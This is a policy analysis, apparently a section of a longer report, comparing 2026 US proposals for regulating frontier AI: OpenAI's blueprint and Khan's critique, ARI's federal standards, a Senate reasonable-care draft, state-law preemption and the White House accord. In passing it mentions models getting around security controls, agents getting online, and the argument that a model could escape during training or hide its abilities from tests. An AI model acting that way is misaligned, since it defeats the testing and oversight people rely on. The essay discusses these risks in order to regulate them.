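Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews OpenAI's text provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She accepts that this arrangement could work for most risks but considers it weakest for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a biological attack.

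Her sharpest criticism is that OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI did not finish evaluating it in time. If CAISI could complete two evaluations a month and companies submitted four, half of the models would be released without a finished evaluation. The backlog would be worst when several companies were racing to release. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the release. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses the problem, since the duty would begin only when CAISI was ready. But CAISI might be ready for this year's models and still fall behind if the number doubled next year.

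The blueprint would also require public frameworks, transparency reports and yearly audits. Khan thinks these reports are the easiest part to put into practice, because Congress could start from the California law and the EU's Code. But she notices that the same company would write the framework, write the report and choose what to redact, while the auditor would check only whether it had followed its framework. She would add five things:

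- a fixed list of contents, with the level of detail;
- a schedule for publication;
- an office that receives the reports;
- someone who can settle disputes over redactions;
- a confidential, complete copy for the regulator.

The last two would make the most difference. An outsider usually can't tell whether a company has hidden a trade secret or an embarrassing test result, but an official with both versions could.

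Khan also worries about terms that OpenAI left undefined. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although the term determines which dangers a company must evaluate, which employees have protection and when the company is liable. Congress had a similar problem with its 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident by June 2026. There is also no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the companies' help and to use figures the companies supply. The companies have much of the expertise, so they should be involved, but Khan wants CAISI to publish the methods and make the final decisions.

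OpenAI asked for more in September, after the Hugging Face breach. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the company now wanted compulsory monitoring for misaligned models, "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. A gate would normally block a model that fails, so OpenAI may have moved closer to Anthropic's position, but the phrase leaves unclear whether officials or the company would decide that a model had failed. The duty to give notice is clearer. It would apply even if nobody was hurt, and it would have been useful in May, when OpenAI's agents first got online.

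Stanciuc adds that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Both laboratories can afford extensive tests, but a new competitor might not be able to. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a toll on start-ups that try to reach the frontier, the size of which depends on a threshold that OpenAI has not set. This is a reason to look closely at who pays, though a rule can serve the companies' interests and still be a good one.

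### Federal standards for the framework itself

Google has also published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. ARI's own August blueprint focuses on the weakness of company-written rules. Under it, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's framework, with input from developers, government scientists and independent researchers.

In the Illinois example, Northmoor 5 passed its audit without extra safeguards because it scored 74 on the virus questions and the company's own threshold was 80. If the federal minimum required safeguards for scores of 60 or higher, Northmoor would have to change its framework and add them. Federal examiners would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. ARI might eventually let accredited private firms help check whether companies follow their frameworks, but it would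 never delegate the decision about whether a framework is good enough.

ARI models these examiners on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. If private firms take part, developers would pay them through a fund the regulator controls, and no firm could depend too heavily on one developer. These rules address a weakness of the Illinois audits, in which the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

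A few senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or selling a model that posed a danger the standards had not foreseen. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would continue for a limited period while the court decided. The government would have to produce substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. This power would suit an emergency such as an agent loose on the internet, but might not cover a model whose danger was several months away.

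ARI's plan resolves the question that Anthropic's leaves open, because a company would know the standard before it trained a model. The main difficulty is keeping that standard up to date. The regulator could tighten the rules in each review but could never reduce the public's safety margin. It could replace an obsolete technical requirement if the new one protected people at least as well, but that could be hard to prove if scientists disagreed about what the old test had measured. The regulator would also have to conduct all the early examinations itself, and the EU's small evaluation unit is not an encouraging precedent.

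### Proof of reasonable care

Senators have discussed a more flexible standard. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that a draft under negotiation in September would let the commerce secretary ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the company's products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge this in federal court.

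Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable, and the senators had published no text. American courts sometimes judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a better filter costs Northmoor $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 3% to 1%. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so refusing to buy it looks careless. If it lowers the chance to only 2.5%, it prevents $5 million of expected harm, and the refusal looks defensible. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster that precisely, so each side would bring its own experts to argue over the figures.

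The Senate draft would still change the purpose of an impact report. California requires Northmoor to publish what it does, while the draft would require it to persuade an official that this is enough, which would make its report much more like a safety case. If Northmoor failed to persuade the official, the official could test the model.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What officials could do after reading the report |
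|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The company | Seek penalties for material violations |
| Ball, 2025 | The company, with outsiders if it chooses | Enforce the publication duties |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A government agency or an authorised private evaluator | Block or reverse a release |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, as well as the company | Recommend safeguards, but not block a release |
| ARI, August 2026 | Government examiners, as well as the company | Enforce minimum standards and issue a short emergency order |
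| Senate draft, September 2026 | Government auditors, as well as the company | Demand proof of reasonable care and block some releases, subject to the courts |

Another draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines a permanent role for CAISI with sections on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would introduce tests before release but keep incident reporting voluntary, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. These priorities seem reversed, because a reporting duty needs far less administration than a national testing programme, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to report it voluntarily.

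### What would happen to the state laws

Congress can override state laws, and it has debated doing so for longer than it has debated testing. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI rules to President Trump's tax law. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*, and supporters then tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. Many legislators did not want to block state rules before there was a national framework.

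The White House announced a framework for a federal law on 20 March 2026. According to Proskauer's legal summary (2026), the framework covers overriding state laws, child safety, copyright and liability, and the administration wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

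Companies fairly complain about duplication. Northmoor may soon have to deal with an office in New York, an auditor in Illinois and emergency officials in California over the same model. But the three laws are similar and partly designed to work together, so for now the burden is smaller than the phrase "patchwork of state laws" suggests.

The greater danger is timing. Khan warns that an override can take effect as soon as Congress chooses, while testing methods, auditors and trained officials take years to put in place. Suppose an override begins on 1 March 2027 and CAISI is ready two years later. For those two years, neither level of government would be checking the models properly, and Illinois might lose its audits before the first one began. If the override lasted three years, the complete federal system would operate for only one year before the states could regulate again.

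OpenAI proposes that federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is "in place". Congress could avoid most of the gap Khan describes by defining that phrase as the day CAISI completes its first evaluations, rather than the day the president signs the bill. ARI proposes a safer rule, under which following federal law would satisfy a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. States could still require more. Companies would face less uniform rules, but no working state safeguard would be replaced by a federal one that was only planned.

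### Those who want a ban and those who want fewer rules

People who would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, think even a blocking power would come too late. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Some supporters have drafted an international agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades.

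Their argument against relying on reports is strong if the premise is right. A model capable enough to escape could do so during training or internal use, before the developer reports anything to officials. Its test results might also be worthless if it could recognise the tests and hide its abilities. And an incident report would be no use after a mistake that killed everyone. But a ban would still require reports, because governments could not tell whether anyone was breaking the agreement without knowing who was planning a large training run and what the resulting models could do. These reports would help enforce a limit, and a favourable one would not entitle a company to exceed it.

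In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. According to Rozen, Trump said in September that existing law already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

Critics often underrate the case for fewer rules. Amodei himself concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. Delay can also reduce safety. A model that finds software flaws helps people repair them, so two months of official tests could leave a hospital exposed to a flaw that the model would have found in a day. Limited early access for defenders would reduce this risk, as Anthropic showed with Mythos Preview, but someone would have to choose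 the defenders.

Political misuse is also a realistic worry. An official who can block a model can delay a company that has annoyed the president, and Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" of Trump's political movement. Amodei proposes protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Court review would help, but a company that won its case after six months might already have lost its lead.

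But officials may already be blocking releases without a law. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, companies would still face delays and political risk even if Congress rejected a blocking power, and they would have no published criteria or clear way to appeal, so people who distrust officials have good reason to want written rules.

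### The White House's voluntary approach

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that it encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. An operator could use the time to find and repair weaknesses in its systems, but 30 days is short for a power company that has to schedule every shutdown.

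The administration then wrote a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asks for its release. It is reasonable to keep the questions in a biological weapons test secret, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the general rules, because companies need to see them to know what officials expect, and the public needs to see them to judge whether officials treat companies equally.

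On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not hack systems in unintended ways.
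- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it includes an outside auditor, which California does not require. It also brought in Meta and xAI, which had declined to answer the OECD's questionnaire. But the reports go to the company's own board, and Mascellino does not mention the government or the public receiving a copy. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

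A board can be a useful reader because its members can dismiss the chief executive, which no state official can do. An independent committee might have questioned OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July. But directors also have a duty to the company, so they may hesitate to approve a delay that protects the public but helps a competitor. The accord also gives nobody the power to object if a company quietly drops its outside auditor next year.

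The signatories and the White House interpret the accord differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord says that legislators might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it only directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and adds no safety or reporting duties.

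### Congress in December 2026

Congress does not seem to have passed any of these proposals by early December. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate negotiations the most likely route to a law in 2026, but found the negotiators divided over how far to go. Stan reports that a central dispute was who should run the safety tests, and that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session to work on a bill before the August recess. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

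Democrats will then control both houses. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the party thinks action is needed because AI is growing rapidly. Its members are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and probably its next chair, has published a framework for catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft bill the same day that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

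Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Londono expects the veto threat to push Congress towards lighter rules. A duty to report incidents may have the best chance of becoming law. Khan found more agreement on it across the June proposals than on anything else, and it would not require officials to decide which models are safe. A power to block releases is much less likely to become law while Trump is president, even though Anthropic, one of the companies it would restrain, has asked for it.
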